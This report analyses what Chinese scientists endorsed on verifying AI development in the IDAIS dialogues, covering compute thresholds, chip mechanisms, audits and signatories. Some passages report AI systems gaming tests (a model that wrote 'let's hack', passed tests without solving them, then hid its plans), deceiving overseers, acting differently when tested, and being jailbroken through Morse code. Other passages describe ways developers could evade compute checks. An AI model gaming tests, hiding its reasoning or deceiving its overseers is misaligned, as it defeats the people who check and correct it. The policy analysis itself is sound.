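# What Chinese scientists have endorsed on verifying AI development in international dialogues

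## Track-two dialogues and the ways to verify AI development

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings at which senior AI scientists and policy scholars from China and the West discuss the risks of advanced AI and sign a joint statement. Five have taken place: near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026. Several statements call for verification, which means checking that a party's claim is true, or that it is keeping a commitment, with evidence that does not depend on that party's word.

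The Chinese scientists' signatures may not show what Beijing would accept. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, lists remarks by individual scientists alongside speeches by Xi Jinping as evidence that China wants to coordinate. How well the scientists' remarks support that claim depends on who they are and exactly what they asked to have checked.

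### Who convenes the meetings, and what a signature means

Diplomats call a meeting of this kind, in which nobody speaks for a government, a track-two dialogue. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, uses "Track 1" for official talks between governments and "Track 1.5" for talks that mix officials with outside experts. Track-two talks can still lead to formal agreements. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, for example, grew out of unofficial discussions that later became official negotiations.

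Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, as FAR.AI recounts in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum, which now organises the series, began as a project inside FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by the time of *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The American Packard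 Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

Signing an IDAIS statement commits the signatory to little beyond having said it, and does not bind Tsinghua or any ministry. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) explains that participants in track-two talks may have contacts in government, but everyone understands them to be speaking in a personal capacity. A comparable text, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), says that contributors' views are their own and not necessarily those of their organisations. Yao, Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan all sit on its steering committee.

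That formal position probably understates what an outsider can learn from a Chinese signature. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, and they expect this to limit what the Chinese side can say. They draw a comparison with the Pugwash Conferences, Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons where Soviet scientists were closer to their government than American scientists were to theirs. On this view, a Chinese scientist who signs a statement has probably judged that its wording is safe to sign at home. The signature is therefore some evidence of what Beijing will tolerate, but much weaker evidence of what it intends.

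### The Chinese participants and their access to the state

Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao has also warned about AI within China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said of more powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

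FAR.AI's list of participants, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. He is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

Xue Lan has the clearest connection to policymaking. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. In April 2026 he spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential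 AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Fu Ying, the diplomat in the group, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. At the time of the Carnegie study, she led Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

Three of these four have another channel, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It debuted in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Unlike the British institute, it did not appear to test models itself or to have its own staff or budget. Among the people who built it, they profile Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy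 of Sciences, but not Zhang. Fu does not appear on its website, but she announced it in Paris and wrote the newspaper article that introduced it.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, though they could not establish the exact relationship. They suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, as a possible sponsor. 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reported for a Chinese technology news site that the head of one of the Commission's centres spoke at a plenary session CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference in July 2025. This is consistent with the Commission being a sponsor but does not prove it.

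The dialogues also reach officials directly. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research body with state funding, co-hosted the March 2024 meeting, and the scientists there presented their proposed red lines (capabilities or behaviours that an AI system must never have or show) to senior Chinese officials, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A participant quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, said that governments including China's had drawn on IDAIS statements in making policy. That claim should be treated with some caution, because the speaker took part in the project and the quoted remark does not name a policy.

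### Three things one could verify

"Verifying AI" can mean at least three different jobs, and someone may endorse one of them without endorsing the others.

One job is to check how a model behaves: whether it will help to build a weapon, say, or deceive its users. Evaluators do this by testing it. Another is to check a developer's safety procedures. Did the company run the tests it promised? Does its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, describe precautions that actually exist? The last job is to check the development itself, meaning which training runs took place, on how much compute and on which chips. (A training run is one continuous process of building a model from data; compute is the computing power it uses, usually counted in arithmetic operations.)

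Behaviour is the hardest of these to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because the science of interpreting models' inner workings is immature. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Dong (2026) points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong is a fellow at the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying led.

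Compute is easier to oversee, mostly for physical reasons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that large-scale training needs big clusters of chips, which are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Chips can also be counted or withheld, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

### How the checks work

In an audit, the developer opens its staff, systems and records to outsiders, who compare what the company says it does with what they find. This can reveal a good deal about procedures, such as whether a safety test took place and what happened to the result. But the auditor might also see sensitive information, including training data, customer data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough for a thief to run it. Between rival states, the auditor may also be a spy. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International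 AI Governance* that states could set up inspections and interviews comparatively quickly, but should not base an agreement on them alone.

Software records are meant to reduce the need to trust people. The basic tool is the cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a piece of data. The string reveals nothing about the data, but if the data is later changed, it no longer matches the string. A developer can therefore hand over strings for its code, training data and model during the training run while keeping the originals. Months later, an inspector can pick an item and check the developer's copy against its string. To keep the item secret even during this check, Harack and colleagues propose running the check in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together, with only the result leaving the centre. A commitment cannot expose work that the developer never logged.

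Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in an AI chip that report or limit how or where someone uses it. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", a feature that seals off a computation and lets outsiders confirm which code ran. An evaluator can then run secret test questions on a developer's secret model. Both can read the testing code beforehand, and neither learns anything except the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount.

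Adding new functions to chips is much harder. It might require cooperation from Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. Engineering may not remove buyers' suspicions either, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer cannot rule out a hidden function. Beijing put questions of this sort to Nvidia in 2025. Estimates from experts consulted for the UN brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

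Off-chip monitoring uses devices placed near the chip, so inspectors don't have to trust the chip itself. Network taps copy or fingerprint the traffic between machines, and power meters record how much energy they draw. Because these devices can use older and simpler components, the two sides could make or inspect them together, and Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce them within months. Meters and bandwidth monitors show patterns of activity but not the content of the computation. Inspectors can check the content through recomputation, in which the tap stores fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, a trusted machine repeats a small sample of the work, and the inspectors compare the results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of such a system that the firm is building on one rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot is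 far smaller than a national fleet of data centres, and a tap is reliable only if inspectors can be sure that no cable bypasses it.

All four methods face what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. Even a data centre's location or total capacity can be a strategic secret. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could within about five years of serious effort.

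### An illustrative treaty

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty requires states to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. They reach the threshold in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

If a developer runs 100,000 chips for a month and declares nothing, testing models will not catch it. Inspectors can only test a model somebody gives them, and the developer can keep this one to itself. Even if inspectors obtained the model, their tests would measure what it can do, which is a poor guide to how many operations went into it. Better algorithms or better data can produce the same ability with less compute, so the developer could still say that it stayed under the limit.

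Chip counts work better. A site with 2,000 of these chips would need about four years to reach the threshold, and some 19 months even at an impossible 100% utilisation, so inspectors can rule it out for any run shorter than 19 months. They cannot rule out the site with 100,000 chips, because the count is the same whether its owner spent the month training a model or answering customers' questions. Workload records can help distinguish the two. The forbidden run takes about 2.9 million chip-days however the developer schedules it, so a developer hiding it must either leave that time unexplained in the records or fill it with false entries, which recomputation might expose.

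Developers could cheat on this too, for example by splitting 100,000 chips across fifty sites of 2,000 each. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread a run across many places with little loss, so their schemes cover small data centres as well as large ones. Smuggled chips would be missing from the count, and a developer could rent capacity in a country outside the treaty. In those cases states would have to fall back on satellite images and intelligence work, which are better at finding buildings and power lines than at determining what the machines inside are computing.

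### Two Chinese words for "verification"

The English word "verification" has at least two Chinese equivalents, with different associations. 验证 (yànzhèng) means checking or validating, and an engineer would use it for a test result or a piece of software. 核查 (héchá) is the arms-control term for establishing whether a state is complying with a treaty, and it brings inspectors to mind.

The official Chinese translation of the 2024 Venice statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), uses 验证 for "verification" throughout. It also uses 验证 for "validated" in reference to safety research, and for automatic checks on a running model. In a few places, it translates "verify" or "check" as 核实 or 确认, everyday words for confirming something. The arms-control term, 核查, never appears, though it would have been natural in the closing passage on how trusted verification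 methods once allowed states to commit to international agreements despite geopolitical tension.

The translator may have used 验证 simply out of habit, since it is the ordinary technical word, but the choice still affects what a Chinese official would think the signatories endorsed. A call for 验证 research sounds like a call for laboratory work, and someone could support it without having thought about foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre. But the same translation also uses 验证 for an arms control task, in which states check one another's declarations of large training runs, possibly through mechanisms on AI chips.

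## 2023 and 2024: from registering training runs to naming AI chips

The scientists moved gradually, over three statements, towards the idea that one state might check another. The first statement, from near Oxford in October 2023, dealt with what each government should require of developers at home. The second, from Beijing in March 2024, added training runs, compute and an international audit. AI chips were first mentioned in the third, from Venice in September 2024, as an example in brackets.

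### Oxford, October 2023

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement from the Berkeley research centre that helped to run the first meeting, includes the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted governments to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They wanted independent auditors to examine the information security and model safety of frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced systems. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside evaluations and after release. The authorities could later compare these predictions with what the systems did, which is a modest form of verification.

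The signatories mention compute once, saying that governments "should monitor large-scale data centers". They did not say how large, or what governments should look for inside. The recommendation concerns domestic regulation, so China and the US would each monitor their own data centres and learn nothing about the other's. The Chinese version uses 监测 (jiāncè), an ordinary word for monitoring that can also be used for air quality.

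The Chinese version is stricter than the English on another point. In the English, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross certain red lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training, whereas in the Chinese they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval (批准), which is close to a licence. The signatories left the red lines to be decided later, but agreed that any system that crosses one should be shut down immediately, along with every copy of it.

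The Chinese scientists who signed at Oxford were largely asking their government to apply familiar methods to a new kind of risk. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, notes in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* that China already had algorithm registration and security reviews, though neither focused on the dangers of frontier models. A draft standard from October 2023 gives an idea of the reviews. Providers would have to sample 4,000 items of training data by hand, with at least 96% passing, and put 1,000 test questions to the model, with at least 90% passing. The standard was mainly about content control, discrimination and privacy.

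### Beijing, March 2024

The scientists defined their red lines at the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, and the signatories planned to add to them:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: without "explicit human approval and assistance", a system must not be capable of copying or improving itself, or of building new systems that match or exceed it.
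- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not be capable of carrying out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
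- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Most of these lines concern what a model can do or how it behaves, so checking them would mostly mean testing models, which is the hardest kind of verification. For example, a model that crosses the deception line could pass the tests for the others. The signatories would require developers to use rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

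Checking the line on self-improvement requires a different kind of evidence. Inspectors could not establish by testing the finished model whether a human had approved and assisted the improvement. They would need records of how the developer worked and a definition of approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a later paper on AI systems that do AI research, points out that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

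To enforce the lines, the signatories asked governments to start registering AI models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds" immediately. At Oxford they had asked for registration by capability alone. Adding a compute threshold could let a government learn of a large run in advance, because a developer can estimate how many operations a run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. But the signatories gave no figure for the threshold and no method for catching a developer who does not register.

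A group of Chinese legal scholars also proposed registration based partly on compute. Their draft national AI law, published on 16 March, a few days after the meeting, would require developers to register "critical AI systems" and test them every year. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, these systems included foundation models above an unspecified scale of compute, parameters or usage. The draft exempted free, open-source models entirely, whereas the Oxford signatories had wanted even open-source copies to be registered.

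The international audit was a bigger step. The signatories proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its domestic regulations meet global standards, "as determined by an international audit". Auditors could judge those regulations largely by reading them, and the signatories did not say whether they could also visit laboratories or data centres. If the auditors found Chinese regulation inadequate, Chinese companies could lose foreign customers. The Chinese government's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced the previous October, stresses respect for national sovereignty in AI and calls for any international AI institution to come out of discussions at the United Nations. The signatories wrote that states "should" adopt the audit, which is arguably more demanding politically than anything the scientists later wrote about chips.

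### How officials in Beijing received the statement

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, said officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement of the forum and its outcomes.

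That reading is plausible for the forum itself, since senior officials are unlikely to have attended an event that Beijing disapproved of. It is less convincing for the outcomes, because the organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception and neither named an official nor said which proposals the officials liked. An official could be enthusiastic about keeping AI away from bioweapons without wanting foreign auditors to assess Chinese law.

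Officials' public statements over the next two weeks did not settle the matter either. On 24 March, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at the British AI safety summit, gave a keynote speech on AI governance at a major forum in Beijing. Wu spoke of AI's potential to threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI found no new official positions in the speech. In an interview that month, the policy scholar Xue Lan went further, suggesting global rules on the worst risks, such as loss of control, comparable to those for civil aviation safety. Concordia AI thought this might mean that Chinese diplomats could be open to such ideas.

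### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting, from 5 to 8 September, was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is much longer than its predecessors and makes three proposals.

One is for emergency agreements. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who signed the statement, explained the need for this in the New York Times' *Sunday Science* by asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves autonomously.

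Some of this was close to official Chinese thinking. On 9 September, the day after the meeting ended, a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that called for tracking and sharing information about safety incidents. It also listed AI becoming uncontrollable as a risk, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that the framework's technical measures did little to address such risks.

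The international body could later set verification standards and use them to check that states were enforcing their own safety rules. The Beijing signatories said market access "should" depend on an audit, but the Venice signatories mentioned it only as one example of an incentive that states could use. They also dropped the compute threshold and defined their thresholds by what a model can do.

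The safety assurance framework is the most detailed proposal, and concerns relations between a developer and its own government. Limited testing would be enough until a model crossed early-warning thresholds, which indicate that it may be approaching a red line. The developer would then have to submit a safety case, which the signatories wanted to be a quantitative analysis that could convince the scientific community. Under the framework, states should require independent audits before deployment, with enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. They could also bar a developer from training the model further or deploying it until outside experts approved its safety case.

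The signatories suggested that checks continue after release, with automatic monitoring of a model's behaviour and software that shuts the model down if it is running in conditions the safety case did not cover. They said national frameworks could differ, but states should work towards recognising one another's.

The last proposal is a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, financed by states, philanthropists and corporations. The funds would pay for basic safety research and for secure verification methods that protect privacy. The signatories wanted them to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. In the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article for the magazine Noema, the target is a third. The official Chinese translation from Tsinghua AIR has 重要比例, "an important proportion", so the vaguer wording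 is probably the final one.

The Oxford and Beijing signatories had wanted developers and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Within weeks of the Beijing meeting, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), spoke publicly in favour of at least 10 or 15%. Concordia AI observed that both he and Zhang Ya-Qin had called for less than the figure they signed, but found it promising that each was publicly backing a minimum for safety spending, a potentially controversial position. Signing a joint text evidently does not mean that a signatory would fully defend every line of it.

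### The passage on chips

The chip mechanisms appear in the statement's proposal for research funds, which limits how much one can read into them. In that part of the statement, states and others "should" fund research. The rest describes what the research might make possible, with more tentative wording for more intrusive checks.

Verification would start with developers. The new methods "would" let states check a company's evaluation results, and whether the precautions in its safety case are really in place. "In the future", the same methods "may" let states verify claims by other states, including their "declarations of significant training runs". This is the first time in the series that the scientists described one government checking what another has trained. Then comes the sentence on chips:

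> "Eventually, comprehensive verification could take place through several methods"

The methods are audits by third parties, software such as audit trails, and hardware, for which the example is "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips".

"Eventually" covers all three methods, but the signatories seem to have been more hesitant about chips than about audits. A few paragraphs earlier, they had asked states to require audits, without any "eventually". They made no such request about hardware, which appears nowhere else in the statement. "Could" presents hardware's role as only a possibility, and "e.g." presents the chip mechanism as one example, so a scientist who preferred monitoring devices on the cables around the chips could also have signed the sentence.

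The Venice statement also leaves out nearly everything a government would want to know before agreeing to such a mechanism, including whether it would only report on a chip's use or could also restrict it, whose chips would carry it, and who would receive the reports. The signatories accepted chip mechanisms as a reasonable subject for research and as a tool that states might one day use on one another. It would therefore be wrong to cite the statement as a Chinese request for tracking devices in chips.

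That is still an endorsement, because the sentence comes right after the one on states' declarations of training runs, and readers would have understood what the chips might be for. The signatories also made it a condition that international collaborations develop the methods and try to break them. A mechanism that one country designed alone and built into the chips it exports would not meet that condition.

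The Chinese translation keeps the structure of the passage but makes small changes. It renders "eventually" as 最终 ("ultimately") and "could" as 可以 ("can"), which is if anything a little firmer. It also adds "governance" to the example, which becomes 硬件支持治理机制 ("hardware-supported governance mechanisms"), so a Chinese reader has less reason to think of an ordinary security feature. For a state's declaration it uses 申报 (shēnbào), the word people use for declaring goods to customs. The translation is softer where the English has states "mutually" enforcing verification methods through incentives and penalties; the Chinese has them supervising one another (相互监督).

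### Who signed

The table shows the signatories from Chinese institutions, based on the participant lists for the three meetings. It leaves out Chinese scientists who work abroad.

| Institution | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, He Tianxing |
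| BAAI | Zhang Hongjiang | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi | Zeng Yi | Zeng Yi |
| Peking University | – | Yang Yaodong | Yang Yaodong |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | – | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
| Zhipu AI | – | Zhang Peng | Tang Jie |
| ByteDance | – | Li Hang | – |
| Other companies | – | Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (AsiaInfo) | – |

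Zhang Ya-Qin very probably signed the Venice statement, although the lists of signatories differ. FAR.AI's version of the IDAIS list includes him, while an unofficial copy of the IDAIS website does not. The unofficial copy seems to have gaps, since it names him among the scientists who convened the meeting and also omits Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whom FAR.AI lists. Zhang's institute also published the official translation under a headline with his name in it, and reported that the scientists attending had reached the consensus together.

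Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who have the closest connections to policymaking, did not sign the Oxford statement but signed both 2024 statements. They and Zeng Yi joined the Venice discussions remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR.

Company support was strongest in Beijing, where the signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, and Li Hang, then head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Neither had previously expressed much concern about the risks of frontier AI, so Concordia AI thought their signatures notable, but it pointed out that the statement did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measure. At Venice the only signatory from a Chinese company was Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua. Li Hang did not sign there, perhaps only because he did not attend, so no one from ByteDance has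 endorsed the passage on chips. Nor has anyone from a Chinese chipmaker, whose engineers would have to build the mechanisms into Chinese chips.

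## 2025: verifiable red lines, and Beijing's questions to Nvidia about chip tracking

The Venice signatories had mentioned AI chips only once. Chinese scientists returned to the subject in spring 2025 through a conference in Singapore, whose research agenda covers hardware in more detail. When the dialogues resumed in Shanghai that July, the scientists focused on AI systems that deceive people and called for red lines that others could verify. Six days after the meeting ended, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips in China could be tracked or shut down remotely.

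### The Singapore research agenda

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technical problems that researchers would need to solve to make AI safer. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the eight-person planning committee, which wrote a draft, sent it to the more than 100 participants from 11 countries at the conference on 26 April, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors also included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several researchers from Tsinghua.

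The chapter on monitoring and intervention discusses hardware three times. Song and colleagues first describe built-in hardware tools that would let a compute provider see who is running what, where and how much. This need not involve another government, because the provider is usually the company that owns the machines. They then suggest that hardware could block or halt a job that fails an authentication check. Finally, they say that if the main obstacle, which they consider to be engineering, is overcome, such mechanisms could play "a unique role in verifying compliance", including with international agreements.

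The last passage, on "compute and hardware tracking", recommends research and intelligence-gathering on the distribution, "both legal and illegal", of AI hardware. Illegal distribution presumably means mostly chips smuggled past American export controls, whose main target is China. This is a surprising recommendation in a document that two prominent Tsinghua scholars helped to plan.

As written, this goes further than Venice, where the scientists left open whether a chip mechanism would only report on a chip's use or could also restrict it. But it is weaker evidence of what the Chinese contributors would accept. Song and colleagues exclude AI policy research from their scope and say that contributors took part as individuals. More importantly, someone can want to know whether a chip could halt an unauthorised job without wanting any government to require such chips. They might even support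 the research because they expect it to expose flaws. To endorse a policy, they would have to accept its drawbacks and take a view on which chips must carry the mechanism, who reads the reports and what happens to a country that refuses, all of which a research agenda can leave open.

The hardware passages are also only a few short paragraphs in a text that covers dozens of topics, including watermarks and the mental health of chatbot users. A contributor who cared mainly about other topics may not have thought hard about chips. Still, the Chinese members of the planning committee had several rounds of comments in which to object, and the passages stayed in. That suggests they do not regard the subject as off limits, at least among scientists.

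Nobody from a Chinese chipmaker is listed among the 2025 contributors. The 2026 edition from the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists Xiao Yajun of Huawei, which designs AI chips. One name on a long list is slight evidence of Huawei's views, but it does mean that someone from a Chinese chip company has taken part in these discussions.

### Could rivals develop verification together?

The Venice signatories wanted international collaborations to develop verification methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether rival states could do this without damaging their own security. It came out nine days before the Singapore conference, and Song and colleagues cite it when they suggest that competitors share an interest in some verification mechanisms. Yoshua Bengio and two members of the Safe AI Forum helped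 write it, but nobody from a Chinese institution did, so it is evidence about what would be safe rather than what China would agree to.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks. For research on verification, they come out roughly as follows:

- **Advancing AI in general.** This is unlikely for most of the work, since a method for proving how much compute a training run used does not make the model any better. Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour are a possible exception, because they could reveal properties that its developers did not know about.
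- **Helping the rival more than oneself.** The partners can often limit a check to information that both already have. The Open Skies Treaty offers a parallel: its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.
- **Exposing secrets.** Designing a mechanism for a chip may require detailed knowledge of existing chips. An inspector who visits a data centre to confirm how much compute it has might also learn about its security systems.
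- **Giving the rival a chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a "verification backdoor" in the shared design, which would later let it appear to comply while cheating. The paper's remedy is to develop the system in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and shared protocols are easier areas for cooperation than evaluations or infrastructure. Joint evaluations might require a country to share techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities, and a partner could use a shared computing cluster to build harmful systems. But they also describe the development of compute verification as "nascent", and say it would need protection against physical tampering or a fallback such as spot checks on chip shipments.

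Their case seems stronger for simple devices than for functions inside advanced chips. Open development is a good defence against hidden flaws in software, but chip companies guard their designs closely. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed hardware would not depend on the AI chip's specification, which avoids part of this problem. In one of their historical examples, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, partly because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A network tap probably comes closer to that simplicity than a modern AI chip does.

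### The Shanghai statement

The Safe AI Forum hosted the fourth IDAIS meeting from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. The scientists wrote that some existing AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. In previous statements they had mostly treated these as future risks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference. Concordia AI read the change as a sign of greater urgency.

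The signatories supported the claim with examples and case studies of AI deception, according to the organisers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. As an example of such deception, Song and colleagues describe a model that wrote "let's hack" while coding and found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

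The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" supported by an international body, and research on AI that is safe by design. The table compares the two statements, using IDAIS's and Concordia AI's accounts of the Shanghai text.

| Subject | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties | Testing and independent audits; a safety case for the most capable models | Rigorous safety evaluations, attempts to make the model misbehave ("red-teaming"), and monitoring before and after release |
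| Red lines | Those from Beijing, plus early-warning thresholds of capability | Actions that AI must never take, which others can verify |
| International body | Brings safety authorities together and could later set verification standards | Coordinates standards and verification |
| Research | Funds for safety and for verification methods | Systems designed to be safe from the start |
| Declared training runs | States may in future verify one another's declarations | Neither account mentions them |
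| AI chips | One possible means of verification, "eventually" | Neither account mentions them |

Neither account mentions compute either. Both are summaries, so the statement could still contain a passing reference, but a summary would be less likely to omit a new proposal on chips. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, also thought that much of its content echoed earlier statements. The Shanghai statement is therefore poor evidence that the scientists had moved closer to endorsing checks on compute. It also isn't evidence that they had changed their minds about the Venice passage, because a meeting about deception would naturally focus on how models behave.

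Red lines on behaviour are hard to verify. Developers can test what a model is able to do before release, but knowing that it never takes a forbidden action requires monitoring it in use. The tests are also unreliable. Song and colleagues write that current methods cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour, and mention a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after its release. The evidence of deception makes such tests even harder to trust.

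The red lines would, however, be less intrusive for states. An international body could compare test results and agree on testing methods without knowing how many chips a country has or where it keeps them. A government that would never open its data centres might still accept this kind of verification.

### Who signed in Shanghai

Fifteen people from Chinese institutions appear on IDAIS's list. Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu Ying and He Tianxing signed again, and his Tsinghua colleague Xu Wei signed for the first time. Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie signed from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong from Fudan University, Tian Tian from the company RealAI and Brian Tse from Concordia AI. Zhu Yibo signed as a co-founder of the AI start-up StepFun. The list does not include Zeng Yi, who had signed the three previous statements, or anyone from the Beijing Academy of AI. The Venice list on the same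 page has gaps, so these absences may mean little.

The most interesting new names are Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. Wei directs its AI institute, where Hu also works, and both chair groups in a national AI industry alliance. Concordia AI describes CAICT as important in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting. If Beijing wanted to turn "verifiable red lines" into tests that Chinese companies must pass, CAICT would be an obvious choice to write them.

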